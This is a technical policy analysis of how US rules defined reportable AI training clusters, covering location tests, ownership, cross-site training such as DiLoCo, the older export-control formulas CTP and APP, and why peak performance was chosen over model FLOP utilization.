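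In Abilene, what counts as one cluster depends on whether buildings are grouped by the developer or the user who controls them. Crusoe, the developer of OpenAI's existing campus, is building a second one next to it for Microsoft. Converge Digest reports that the Microsoft campus will have two buildings, each with up to 336 megawatts of computing equipment. Just across the county line, Vantage is building a ten-building campus for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* projects that this campus will have the capacity of 4.2 million H100s by the end of 2028, about four times that of the existing campus. Grouping by developer would combine OpenAI's existing campus with Microsoft's, while grouping by user would combine the two OpenAI campuses and leave out Microsoft's.

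An availability zone or a cloud region could cover a much wider area. SemiAnalysis describes a group of Google sites in Iowa and Nebraska, with three about 15 miles apart and another about 50 miles away. Google is upgrading them with high-bandwidth fiber. Treating them as one system makes sense to an engineer, but "physically co-located" poorly describes machines 50 miles apart.

### Whose cluster it is

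Anyone who would "acquire, develop, or possess" a cluster had to report it. At Abilene, Crusoe developed the buildings, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Oracle most clearly possesses the cluster. Crusoe could argue it developed buildings, not a cluster. OpenAI could argue it only buys a service, though an official might answer that a company with exclusive use of a site has in effect acquired the cluster.

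A cluster's owner, user and landlord are often different companies. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 datacenter and Anthropic as its user. At Prometheus, Meta owns the chips, but the datacenter companies QTS and Vantage own some of the buildings. A landlord that provides only space, power and cooling probably does not possess the machines inside.

The order does not limit the reporting duty to one company per cluster. If Oracle and OpenAI both reported the Abilene cluster, an official adding up the totals would count the same chips twice. Each report would therefore need to identify the cluster's owner and its user.

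Renting the machines to many customers does not split a cluster, because the definition depends on how the machines are connected. Suppose a cloud company rents out 120,000 connected H100s in groups of 100. The company still possesses a cluster with a peak of 1.19 × 10^20 operations per second, while each customer can use about 10^17, a thousandth of the threshold. The company would have to report the cluster even if no customer ever trained a large model, unless the phrase "for training AI" in the definition describes the cluster's purpose.

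The definition is harder to apply when several owners share a building. Suppose two companies each keep 60,000 H100s in a rented building and connect them to its central switches at 400 Gbit/s. The definition does not mention ownership, so read literally, it treats the two sets as one cluster of 1.19 × 10^20 operations per second. But neither company possesses the whole cluster, and each may not know how many chips the other has. Counting each owner's machines separately is the only workable approach, and it is consistent with placing the duty on whoever possesses the cluster.

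The order does not address how that approach applies to subsidiaries. BIS's 2024 proposed rule defines a company to include "any other organized group of persons". BIS could have argued that a parent company and its subsidiaries are such a group, but the rule does not specify whether to add their machines together.

### How developers train across sites

Since 2023, developers have trained models across several sites, which makes the single-datacenter condition less realistic. They do so mainly because one site may not have enough land or power. Some build very fast links between sites and train in the usual way, exchanging gradients at every step. Others change the training method so that the sites exchange much less data.

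Microsoft has taken the first approach with its Fairwater datacenters. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes sites in different states working on one training job over dedicated fiber. The two sites are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire. A signal in fiber takes about 5 microseconds per kilometer, so it would need almost 6 milliseconds to travel between them even in a straight line. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) gives the speed between GPUs within a site as 800 Gbit/s and reports that the company added over 120,000 miles of fiber in a year. Microsoft has not published the speed of the link between the sites or how much training slows down when they work together.

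Epoch AI's study of training across sites does estimate the slowdown, for a much larger hypothetical system. It imagines 23 datacenters in the eastern United States, with 10 gigawatts of power in total, on a fiber network 4,800 kilometers long. They train a model with 72 trillion weights, and each step takes 4.8 seconds. Sending one 16-bit copy of the gradient between neighboring sites at 6 million Gbit/s takes:

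72 × 10^12 × 16 bits ÷ (6 × 10^15 bits per second) = 0.19 seconds

The trip around the network adds 0.024 seconds. Even if the chips sat idle throughout the exchange, training would take less than 5 percent longer. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the datacenters.

The 5 percent figure depends on processing 1.1 billion tokens in each step. Epoch AI extrapolated that number from smaller experiments, and DeepSeek used at most 63 million tokens per step for its V3 model. If a step could process only a quarter of that 1.1 billion, it would take 1.2 seconds, and the same exchange could lengthen training by 18 percent. Developers can avoid some of this delay by continuing to compute during the exchange.

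Epoch AI reports that Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two datacenters 1,000 kilometers apart. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses while they can get enough power, because long links add points of failure and require permits in several states.

Google's DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", takes the second approach. Each site has a full copy of the model and trains it for a number of steps without contacting the others. It then subtracts its current weights from those it had at the last exchange, which shows how far its copy has moved. The sites average these differences:

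average change = sum over all sites of (weights at last exchange − current weights) ÷ number of sites

They use the average to update a shared version of the model, carrying over some of the direction of earlier updates, and then continue from there. Exchanging data every 24 steps instead of every step cuts total traffic by a factor of 24.

The original DiLoCo sent the whole model at once, so it still needed a fast link for short periods. Streaming DiLoCo, a later version, divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times while the chips keep computing, but the sites still have to wait for the slowest one. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, a central program waits for a short grace period, then collects fragments from whichever sites are ready, and the other sites catch up later.

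*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a Google post on the training method of the same name, reports that the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions with links of only 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronization. In a simulation with eight datacenters, the method needed 0.84 Gbit/s of bandwidth, compared with 198 Gbit/s for standard training.

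Models trained with the method averaged 64.1 percent on a set of benchmarks, slightly below the 64.4 percent for standard training. The paper reports that the method compares better with standard training as models grow, but its comparisons stop at 9 billion parameters, so they do not show whether the gap stays this small for the largest models.

Decoupled DiLoCo also makes the size of a cluster harder to define, because groups of chips can join and leave during training. In one experiment, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on four groups continuously and on sixteen when spare capacity was available, which shortened training by 38 percent with no clear loss of quality. The groups can use different generations of chips. A company could therefore report a peak for such a system that quadruples from one day to the next, with both figures accurate.

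### What the proposed rule would have merged

In its 2024 proposed rule, BIS dropped the single-datacenter condition. The Federal Register text keeps a networking test and a peak-performance test but does not limit where the machines are. BIS did not mention or explain the change. It wrote that it had included the order's technical conditions and asked for comments on "updated" conditions.

Without the condition, there would have been no dispute over halls, buildings and campuses. Each of the three sites in the table would have been one reportable cluster, as long as its buildings had fast enough links, and so would Prometheus, including its tents.

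Under the proposed rule, sites in different states could also have counted as one cluster. Microsoft's Atlanta site has the capacity of about 769,000 H100s, by Epoch AI's estimate, or roughly 7.6 × 10^20 operations per second in a 16-bit format. It would have been a separate cluster under the order, but the proposed rule would probably have combined it with the Wisconsin site and the older supercomputers that Microsoft has connected to the same network. Some of those supercomputers may be too small to report alone, but their capacity would have counted toward the total.

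Meta has long run a high-bandwidth network between its datacenters, most of which serve its apps. If that network has links of over 300 Gbit/s along every route, the rule would have counted all of Meta's accelerators as one cluster, including those that never work on the same job. The rule also applied to American companies' foreign branches, so machines abroad could have counted toward the total.

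A merged total can greatly overstate what the sites could do together, as it can for two halls joined by one cable. Under the proposed rule, a single 400 Gbit/s link would be enough to join two sites, but sending one copy of the gradient for Epoch AI's 72-trillion-weight model over that link would take 48 minutes. The same link could be ample for a smaller model trained with DiLoCo. The speed that sites need to train together depends on the model and the training method, so no single threshold can identify which sites are able to do it.

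Companies could have argued against combining sites in this way by citing the words "data center networking". Microsoft calls its long-distance network an AI WAN (wide area network), and engineers commonly distinguish a WAN, which connects sites, from the network inside a datacenter. On that reading, the links between Atlanta and Wisconsin would not count, and the definition would again depend on location. BIS may not have intended this, since its request for comments refers only to "networking".

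### Whether to keep a location test

The best argument for a location test is that officials can check it, because a large cluster needs land, power and cooling that its owner cannot easily hide. *Compute at Scale* (2023), a study of the datacenter industry, lists the power of an eight-H100 server as 10.2 kilowatts. At that rate, a threshold-sized cluster of 101,000 H100s would need about 129 megawatts before cooling. The study estimates that between 110 and 225 datacenters in the world had more than 100 megawatts, which suggests that few places could have held such a cluster in 2023.

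Outsiders such as Epoch AI can learn a lot about such sites from satellite images, permits and other public records. In August 2026, Epoch AI used infrared drone video to work out which of six tents at Prometheus were running. The roof vents of four were bright, and the power plant next to them was operating at about 69 percent of capacity, close to the two thirds expected if four of the six tents were running. Satellite images cannot show whether two buildings share a network or how fast it is. Officials would have to rely on the owner's records or go inside to find out.

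As chips improve, smaller sites can reach the threshold. At Abilene's power per GPU, a cluster of GB200s reaches 10^20 operations per second in a 16-bit format with about 82 megawatts, and a cluster of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs needs about 62. These are still large sites, but there are more of them. The federal government already measures datacenter size by power for other purposes. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) describes financial support for datacenters that need more than 100 megawatts of new power.

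The case for dropping the test is that a model's abilities do not depend on how many sites its developer used. A company can also avoid a location test by spreading its capacity over several sites. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports a related worry that training across sites will make it much harder for governments to track who has enough computing power for a frontier model.

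For now, the worry that a location test would miss training spread across sites seems stronger in theory than in practice. The largest developers are building campuses many times the size of the threshold, and each campus would be reportable on its own. Training over the ordinary internet is growing about 20-fold a year, but Epoch AI considers it unlikely that such projects will reach frontier amounts of computing power this decade. A location test would already cover most of the companies best able to train across sites.

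BIS's proposal to replace the location test with a network test therefore seems unwise. It would have closed a gap that few companies have a reason to use, but the resulting reports might have combined a company's whole fleet into one cluster. BIS could have counted each campus separately and required owners to list the fast links between their campuses, with the speed of each. Officials would then have had a figure for each place they could inspect, and enough information to work out which campuses could be used together to train a model.

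## Peak-performance measures in earlier export controls

American law was rating computers by theoretical peak performance more than thirty years before the 2023 order, to decide which machines a company could sell abroad without a license. The government used composite theoretical performance from 1991 and replaced it with adjusted peak performance in 2006. In 2022 BIS added a definition of "supercomputer". The technical notes to these measures resolve several questions that the order left open, including how to treat short number formats and when to add machines together.

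### Composite theoretical performance

Composite theoretical performance (CTP) rates a computer in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). *Computers* (1994), a rule from the Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS), sets out the calculation in three steps.

The first step finds the rate of each computing element, typically one arithmetic unit. For floating-point arithmetic, the rate in Mtops is:

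R = 1 ÷ time in microseconds for one addition or one multiplication, whichever is faster

The formula used the shortest execution time that the manufacturer certified. An element that did an addition and a multiplication in the same cycle counted as two elements, so a multiply-accumulate counted as two operations before any adjustments. The formula tripled the time of an integer addition, which reduced the credited performance of integer units to a third. The 2023 order, by contrast, counts integer and floating-point operations equally.

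The second step adjusts the rate for word length, the number of bits in each number:

TP = R × (1/3 + word length ÷ 96)

A 64-bit operation counted in full, a 32-bit operation as two thirds, a 16-bit operation as a half and an 8-bit operation as five twelfths. If an element could handle several lengths, the length that gave the highest result counted.

The third step adds up the elements, starting with the fastest, and discounts all but the first:

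CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + C₃ × TP₃ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

For elements that share memory, the factor C is 0.75, according to the Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List* (2001), which repeats the method. For elements that only exchange data over links, it falls as the computer grows:

| Position of the element | Factor C with fast links |
|---|---|
| 2nd to 32nd | 0.75 |
| 33rd to 64th | 0.60 |
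| 65th to 256th | 0.45 |
| 257th onward | 0.30 |

Slow links reduced these factors further. If an element's links carried less than 20 megabytes per second in total, its factor shrank in proportion, although the 2nd to 12th elements were exempt if each was rated above 50 Mtops. The rules did not combine the performance of machines on a local area network.

Suppose a computer has 1,000 processors, each of which completes one 64-bit operation per cycle at 100 MHz. A cycle lasts 0.01 microseconds, so each processor has a rate of 100 Mtops. With fast links and no shared memory, the rating is:

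CTP = 100 × (1 + 31 × 0.75 + 32 × 0.60 + 192 × 0.45 + 744 × 0.30) = 35,305 Mtops

The same processors could have very different ratings:

| How the 1,000 processors are connected | Rating (Mtops) |
|---|---|
| Plain sum, with no discount | 100,000 |
| Shared memory | 75,025 |
| Special links, 20 megabytes per second or more for each processor | 35,305 |
| Special links, 10 megabytes per second for each processor | 18,115 |
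| Local area network | 100 |

The 2023 order simply sums the performance of any machines that pass its networking test. CTP gave partial credit for partial connection, which seems better for a case like two halls joined by one cable. It also measured links at each element, by adding up the data rates of every channel connected to it. The order's drafters could have used that method to settle whether 100 Gbit/s applies to a port or to a whole machine. However, CTP's link speed of 20 megabytes per second (0.16 Gbit/s) is now outdated, since a single 100 Gbit/s link is 625 times as fast.

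The word-length adjustment would not have solved the order's problem with number formats either. For an H100, it reduces the dense 16-bit rating from 989 trillion operations per second to 495 trillion, and the 8-bit rating from 1,979 trillion to 825 trillion. The adjusted 8-bit rating is still 1.67 times the 16-bit one, whereas the two are almost equal under total processing performance, the chip measure that BIS uses now.

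The notes to CTP contain a principle relevant to the argument over sparsity, which is that a computer should not get a higher rating for multiplications it can finish early because the answer is obvious. They exclude "extraordinarily short execution times" for operations on predetermined numbers, such as multiplication by 0 or 1. The drafters were not thinking of 2:4 sparsity, which no chip had at the time.

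### How often the limits rose

In February 1994 the Bureau of Export Administration raised the threshold for a "supercomputer" from 195 Mtops to 1,500 Mtops. According to the bureau's notice, the United States was already seeking agreement on a threshold of 2,000 Mtops.

Exporters of less powerful machines had a separate level to watch, above which national-security controls applied. It rose much faster:

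| Date | Control level (Mtops) |
|---|---|
| February 1994 | 260 |
| 1998 | 2,000 |
| October 2001 (in force) | 6,500 |
| Just before December 2003 | 28,000 |
| December 2003 | 190,000 |

The last increase comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). Over the whole period of just under ten years, the level rose about 730-fold, equivalent to doubling roughly once a year.

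Many exports above the control level qualified for an exception and needed no individual license. The limits on that exception rose over time. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), issued in March, set them at 33,000 Mtops for one group of countries and 20,000 for civilian buyers in a more sensitive group. Seven months later, the Bureau of Export Administration's second *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) raised them to 45,000 and 28,000. By March 2002 the limit was 190,000, according to the Bureau of Export Administration (2002). The Bureau cited advances in computing as the reason in all three rules.

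The defense authorization act for fiscal year 1998 slowed some of these increases by requiring the president to send Congress a report 60 days before changing the level for sensitive countries.

An ordinary server shows why officials could not leave the numbers alone. The US Department of Commerce's 2006 guide describes a server with four 2.6 GHz AMD processors, each able to do one 64-bit multiply-accumulate per cycle. Under the CTP formula, a single processor rates at least:

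2,600 + 0.75 × 2,600 = 4,550 Mtops

That is three times the 1994 level for a supercomputer. The server's four processors together rate at least 16,250 Mtops, well over the control level of October 2001, so a limit set for rare machines had come to cover equipment that any company could buy.

The 10^20 threshold of 2023 would probably have needed repeated increases, like those in earlier export controls, if its purpose was to single out the largest clusters, but it did not last long enough for that.

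### Adjusted peak performance

In April 2006 the government replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP). The United States and Japan had proposed the new measure to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate their export controls on weapons and on civilian goods with military uses. The group had adopted it in December 2005.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) gives several reasons for replacing CTP. CTP was difficult to calculate, and it counted short operations that were of little use for scientific work. Cheap, ordinary processors had gained sound and video instructions that did many of these operations at once, and counting them could overstate a system's scientific capability by as much as a factor of two. As a result, CTP gave ordinary systems ratings similar to those of vector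 supercomputers, which officials considered much more important for national security. A vector processor applies one instruction to a long row of numbers, and in practice such machines came closer to their peak performance on many scientific problems.

According to the guide, calculating CTP sometimes required secret details of a computer's design, and even with those details, experts had trouble agreeing on the result.

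APP has a simpler formula:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is a processor's peak rate in trillions of floating-point operations per second, counting only additions and multiplications of at least 64 bits. The weight W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other kind. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT). A chip counts as a vector processor if it has built-in vector instructions, at least two vector units and at least eight registers that each hold 64 or more numbers. The video instructions in ordinary processors did not meet this definition.

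The weights in Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) account for the typical efficiency of each class of machine, so APP is not a pure peak measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose 0.9 for vector processors after looking at applications and results on Linpack, a standard supercomputer test, and describes 0.3 as a rough approximation of how other machines compared. The weights are written into law so that nobody has to test the computer itself.

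The agency had considered other measures proposed since 1999, which ranged from counting processors to including the speed of memory and of the links between processors. It rejected them all because they were hard to define or required manufacturers to disclose even more information than CTP did. APP therefore dropped the link speeds that CTP had used.

### Clusters of ordinary parts

Without link speeds, APP needed another way to decide which processors belonged together. Processors counted together if they shared memory or used specially designed hardware to act as one machine. They did not count together if they were joined by a standard network. The guide names Ethernet and InfiniBand as standard networks, and rates a cluster that uses them as if it were its fastest single node. Some of its examples show how much depended on this:

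| System | Processors | Connection | APP (WT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cray XT3 | 1,024 | Special network | 1.60 |
| NEC SX-8 (vector) | 512 | Special network | 7.37 |
| SGI Altix 4700 | 10,240 in 20 nodes | InfiniBand and Ethernet between nodes | 0.98 |
| Cluster of four-processor servers | Any number | Ethernet | 0.006 |

The new control level was 0.75 weighted teraflops (WT). The Cray and the Ethernet cluster use AMD processors rated at 0.00156 WT each. A Cray with 481 of these processors was over the level, while an Ethernet cluster with a million would rate less than a hundredth of it, because its rating covers only one node. The Altix's rating also covers only one of its 20 nodes. Adding up all 10,240 processors would have given 19.7 WT.

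This was partly an admission that controls on such clusters could not work. The Bureau of Industry and Security cites the growth of clusters built from ordinary parts as one reason for its review, and says the 0.75 WT level took account of Chinese clusters of this kind already in the Top500 ranking. China could buy ordinary servers from many suppliers and connect them itself, so refusing to sell it a finished machine of similar speed would have achieved little.

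Officials tried to stop buyers from assembling controlled computers out of smaller pieces. The 2001 Export Administration Regulations covered circuit boards designed to be combined into a computer above the control level, and equipment that linked computers at more than 1.25 gigabytes per second (10 Gbit/s). But a server sold as an ordinary product was not controlled merely because its buyer might later connect it to others.

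The 2023 order reversed the treatment of standard networks. Nearly every large AI cluster uses Ethernet or InfiniBand, so under the 2006 guide a cluster of 100,000 H100s would have the rating of one server. The difference could be due to who has to do the calculation. An exporter may not know how a buyer will connect the machines, while the owner of a finished cluster does. Neither the order nor the earlier rules give this explanation.

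The 64-bit requirement would also have been a poor fit for AI. A processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic has an APP of zero. Google's Ironwood chips have no 64-bit rating, so the APP of even a full pod would probably come only from its host processors.

The guide does answer some questions about chips that the order's text leaves open:

- If two kinds of arithmetic unit can work at the same time, their weighted ratings add together. If they cannot do so effectively, only the larger rating counts. The guide leaves out the NEC machine's ordinary units because using them and the vector units fully at once was nearly impossible. The same test could decide whether to add an H100's matrix and general-purpose units.
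- Spare processors that programs cannot use do not count.
- A computer that only the manufacturer can speed up, for a fee, has the rating it had when shipped. This would not help an owner who lowers a chip's power limit, because the owner can raise it again.

### The 2022 supercomputer definition

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defined a "supercomputer" by both speed and volume. A system must have a "collective maximum theoretical compute capacity" of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, "within a 41,600 ft3 or smaller envelope". A petaflop is 10^15 floating-point operations per second. The definition is in section 772.1 of the export regulations, and BIS still uses the same wording.

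The definition is part of a control on how buyers use certain items. An exporter needs a license to supply those items, including chips, if it knows they will help someone design, build, run or repair a supercomputer in China. BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial, except for some users in China headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries. It expected these requirements, along with related ones for chip factories, to bring five extra applications a year. In October 2023 BIS extended the supercomputer control from China and Macau to the other countries in its group D:5, which covers countries under US arms embargoes.

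BIS linked supercomputers to the design and testing of nuclear weapons and missiles, which helps explain why the definition uses 64-bit and 32-bit thresholds. The rule also mentions AI, but the definition has no threshold for 16-bit or shorter formats.

The volume limit is a location test with a number attached. A note to the definition gives the example of racks that measure 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet, or 104 cubic feet each. The limit therefore corresponds to:

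41,600 ÷ 104 = 400 racks

They would cover 6,400 square feet, a square room 80 feet on each side. The envelope can include the empty space between racks and extend over adjacent floors. This is much more precise than "a single datacenter" and avoids having to decide whether a tent or a campus counts as one.

The definition still leaves unclear how it applies to machines too big for the envelope. If the whole system had to fit inside, the largest AI clusters would not be supercomputers, which would be absurd. The better reading is that 100 petaflops have to fit inside, however far the rest of the system extends. Under that reading, the 400-rack figure is a test of how densely the owner has packed the machines, not a limit on the system's size.

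An owner could try to stay below the limit by spreading the machines out. An H100 has a 64-bit peak of 67 trillion operations per second, so about 1,490 of them, filling 187 servers, reach 100 petaflops. On a single floor, the owner would have to give each server more than 34 square feet to keep every 6,400-square-foot area below the limit. This is possible, though it wastes space and requires longer cables.

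The definition requires only that the machines operate together as a "system" and sets no minimum network speed. A second note describes typical supercomputers as having thousands of closely coupled processor cores.

### 10^20 beside the 2022 definition

The order's figure of 10^20 is 100,000 petaflops, or 1,000 times the 2022 definition's threshold of 100 petaflops at 64 bits. That comparison is fair only if the order's figure is also for 64-bit arithmetic. The 2022 definition treats 200 petaflops at 32 bits as equivalent to 100 at 64 bits. BIS did not extend this pattern to fewer bits, but doubling the threshold each time the number of bits halves would give 400 petaflops at 16 bits and 800 at 8 bits. The order's figure would then be 250 times the threshold at 16 bits and 125 times the threshold at 8 bits.

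Actual chips do not follow the pattern exactly, so counting them gives a different answer. The table uses dense ratings.

| Chip | 2022 definition, 64-bit test | 2022 definition, 32-bit test | 10^20 in BF16 | 10^20 in FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM | 1,490 | 2,990 | 101,000 | no rating |
| Rubin | 3,030 | 1,540 | 25,000 | 2,900 |

A cluster meets the 2022 definition if it passes any one of the definition's tests. With H100s, reaching the order's threshold in BF16 takes 68 times as many chips as meeting the 2022 definition. With Rubin GPUs, it takes 16 times as many in BF16 and less than twice as many in FP4.

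The 32-bit figures are for ordinary single-precision arithmetic. Nvidia's TF32 is also a 32-bit format but keeps fewer significant digits. If it counted as single precision, about 400 H100s would reach the threshold. The 2022 definition does not mention TF32, so which 32-bit formats count is still open to dispute.

At the order's scale, a volume limit that made sense for AI clusters in one year could be far too small or too generous a few years earlier or later. If each of the 400 racks held four eight-GPU servers, they would contain 12,800 H100s, with a 16-bit peak of 1.27 × 10^19 operations per second. That is about an eighth of the order's threshold of 10^20, so a rule that covered only clusters reaching the threshold within the same volume would have exempted every such cluster in 2023. With 72 Rubin GPUs in each rack, 348 racks would reach 10^20 in BF16.

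### What the order kept and left out

Section 4.2 of the order gives no source for its definition, so any link to the export measures is an inference. The closest match is in the wording, as the order's "theoretical maximum computing capacity" is almost the same phrase as the 2022 definition's "maximum theoretical compute capacity". Both definitions also combine a peak-performance measure with a location test. The order's definition was probably based on the 2022 one or written with it in mind.

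If so, the drafters replaced the volume limit with "a single datacenter", perhaps because a cluster of 100,000 chips needs far more than 400 racks. They also dropped the number format, possibly because the 64-bit and 32-bit figures suited scientific computing and they had no agreed format for AI, though they may have left the details to the Commerce Department.

The lack of a technical note was the more serious loss, because the 2023 order gave owners a number without a written procedure. Even the short note on APP specifies the operations to count, the length of the numbers and the processors to leave out. *Back to Bits* (Hawkins and Vuduc, 2025) treats the government's repeated changes of formula as a sign that it lacks a principled way to compare computers. That is a fair criticism of any particular formula, but CTP and APP each gave exporters a written procedure.

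The order also applied no discounts. Under CTP's factors for processors without shared memory, each chip after the 256th would add only 30 percent of its rating, even with fast links. If each H100 counted as one element, a cluster would have needed about 337,000 of them to reach 10^20 in a 16-bit format, compared with 101,000 under the order.

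## Why the law used peak and not achieved throughput

Section 4.2 of the 2023 order rates clusters by "theoretical maximum" capacity without giving a reason. BIS kept the measure in its 2024 proposed rule and did not explain it in the Federal Register notice, so any explanation has to be inferred. Habit may account for much of the choice, because American export controls had rated computers by peak performance since 1991. But the drafters could have chosen achieved throughput, the rate of useful operations that a cluster delivers on a real job. That rate is usually less than half the peak, so the choice of measure affects which clusters the definition covers.

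The drafters may have chosen peak for reasons like those *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives for a related measure, the total number of operations in a training run. The paper defends using this total to pick out AI models that deserve official attention. Developers can estimate it before training starts, it is easy to calculate, outsiders can verify it, and a developer cannot easily reduce it without making the model worse. The paper mentions the cluster threshold only in a footnote, as one that concerns the "mere possession" of hardware. But the same tests can be applied to a cluster's speed, and peak passes most of them more easily than achieved throughput does.

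### Model FLOP utilization

Engineers usually compare achieved throughput with peak by calculating model FLOP utilization (MFU), which Google introduced in a 2022 paper on its language model PaLM. NVIDIA (2026) explains it as the number of tokens a job processes per second, divided by the number it could process if every chip ran at its peak. In terms of operations, this is:

MFU = tokens per second × operations per token ÷ (number of chips × peak of each chip)

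MFU counts only the operations that the model requires. Developers often save memory during training by discarding intermediate values and calculating them again later, and MFU excludes this repeated work. An older measure, hardware FLOP utilization, includes the repeated work, so it can rise without training getting any faster.

For an 8-billion-parameter model, *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) counts 57.9 billion operations per token. A GB200 GPU has a 16-bit peak of 2,500 trillion operations per second, so it could process at most about 43,200 training tokens per second. If it processes 17,300, its model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is 40 percent.

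Part of the gap between peak and achieved throughput comes from work that takes time but adds almost nothing to the operation count. NVIDIA cites a 2021 study of BERT, an early language model, in which matrix multiplication made up almost all of the operations but only 61 percent of the running time. Even if the matrix units had run at peak for all of that time, MFU could not have been much above 61 percent.

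Large jobs lose more time because the chips have to work together. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, estimates that communication causes a loss of 10 to 15 percent on 64 GPUs. Developers also often divide a model into stages on different GPUs, and some of those GPUs are idle at the beginning and end of each batch. The handbook estimates that this causes a further loss of 15 to 25 percent when there are four stages. It advises developers to aim for an MFU above 40 percent.

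### How far real training falls short

Several well-known older training runs came close to that target or passed it. Google reported 46.2 percent for PaLM in 2022 and estimated 21.3 percent for OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for the largest Llama 3 model in 2024, on up to 16,384 H100s.

Recent figures from Nvidia are lower. Pedersen and colleagues reviewed a group of large clusters inside the company and found that training MFU averaged about 20 percent over two weeks, well below the 35 to 50 percent they describe as healthy. They also found an average of 25.1 percent across 608 training jobs that a research group ran on H100s in August and September 2025. The nine largest jobs, on 5,888 GPUs each, averaged only 13.6 percent. Many of the 608 jobs may have been experiments that nobody had carefully tuned, so they probably reflect ordinary use better than what a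 developer can achieve on its most important model.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives MFU for different stages of training one language model. In the main stage, MFU was 21 percent during steady training but averaged 18 percent, because the job was slow to regain speed after each restart. In later stages, which used longer passages of text, it fell to 13.7 percent and then 7.7 percent. These figures omit the operations that compare tokens with one another. Those operations were only about 2 percent of the total in the main stage, but their share grows with the length of the text, so the last two figures probably understate how much computation the chips were doing.

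Utilization determines how long a cluster at the reporting threshold would take to reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations. At full peak it would take 11.6 days. At 40 and 20 percent it would take:

10^26 ÷ (0.40 × 10^20) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days

10^26 ÷ (0.20 × 10^20) = 5 million seconds, or 58 days

The table repeats this calculation for the published figures. It assumes that each MFU uses the same number format as the cluster's rating.

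| Training run | MFU | Days to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM (2022) | 46.2% | 25 |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 38–43% | 27–30 |
| Average of Nvidia's 608 jobs (2025) | 25.1% | 46 |
| Beam, main stage, steady (2026) | 21% | 55 |
| Beam, main stage, average (2026) | 18% | 64 |
| Beam, longest texts (2026) | 7.7% | 150 |

If the order had set its threshold at 10^20 achieved operations per second, far fewer clusters would have qualified. Based on the H100's dense 16-bit rating, a cluster would have needed about 253,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization, or 506,000 at 20 percent, compared with 101,000 under the peak measure.

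### Rating a cluster before it exists

BIS wanted owners to report planned clusters up to six months ahead, when the machines might not have arrived. An owner can't measure achieved throughput at that stage, but it knows the cluster's theoretical peak as soon as it has chosen the chips.

A company could instead forecast the achieved throughput, as Meta did when planning its GB200 site. Heim and Koessler point out that companies plan training runs carefully because each run can cost millions of dollars. But a forecast depends on software and models that may not be finished, and officials would have trouble telling whether a low forecast was honest.

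Peak is also easier for an outsider to check. An official needs the purchase order and the manufacturer's specification sheet, neither of which reveals anything about the owner's models. To check achieved throughput, the official would also need the number of operations per token, which depends on the model's size and design and on the length of its training texts. Developers often keep these details secret. Heim and Koessler favor training totals partly because a cloud provider can help verify them without seeing such details.

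The order left open which rating on the specification sheet to use. Better drafting could fix that, but it could not make a cluster's achieved throughput measurable before the cluster exists.

### Mistakes in operators' own measurements

An operator's measurement can be badly wrong even when nobody intends to mislead. Pedersen and colleagues describe a job on 288 GPUs whose reported MFU was 54.27 percent, which made it look like one of the best in Nvidia's fleet. Counters built into the chips gave 25.58 percent.

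The model had many specialized parts, called experts, and used only some of them for each token. It compressed each token's representation from 2,048 numbers to 512 before sending it to the experts. The software that calculated MFU counted operations as if the experts worked on all 2,048, so its count was about three times the number the model needed. The corrected MFU was 18.45 percent, which is lower than the counters' reading. That reading covers everything the matrix units do, including work that MFU leaves out.

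The software also treated every layer of a model as the same kind, even when the model had several kinds. This separate mistake led it to report 24.51 percent for one job when the counters showed 15.56 percent. Together, the two mistakes affected 82 of the 608 jobs. Nvidia's own researchers encountered these errors on Nvidia's chips with one of its standard training programs, so other companies can expect similar errors.

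For another of Nvidia's jobs, the software reported 26 percent utilization while the counters showed 34 percent. The software had left out the recalculation of discarded values, and adding it raised the figure to 33 percent. Pedersen and colleagues treat the original figure as a miscalculation, but it was the correct MFU under Google's definition, which excludes repeated work. If Nvidia's engineers can disagree with the standard definition, companies' figures would measure different things under a law that simply required them to report "utilization."

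Even a published benchmark has to rely on assumptions. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), which compares AI computing systems, estimates a model's operations from the number of parameters the model uses per token, or from its total parameters if that number is unavailable. For Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which uses 55 billion of its 550 billion parameters per token, using the total would raise the estimate almost tenfold.

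A mistake of this size could determine whether the owner of a cluster near the threshold had to report. A company that wanted to stay below the threshold would also have little reason to look for mistakes that made its cluster seem slower.

Despite these errors, achieved throughput can be estimated from the chips' counters, which record the share of time the matrix units are busy. Multiplying that share by the ratio of the actual clock speed to the maximum gives an estimate of utilization without any information about the model. In a month of training on 6,144 GB200 GPUs, this estimate was within one percentage point of the reported MFU on average. At the time of its review, Nvidia had MFU figures for only about 20 percent of its workloads, but the counters could cover all of them. A law could require counter readings and avoid most of the arithmetic errors, although the readings would still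 depend on what the owner was running.

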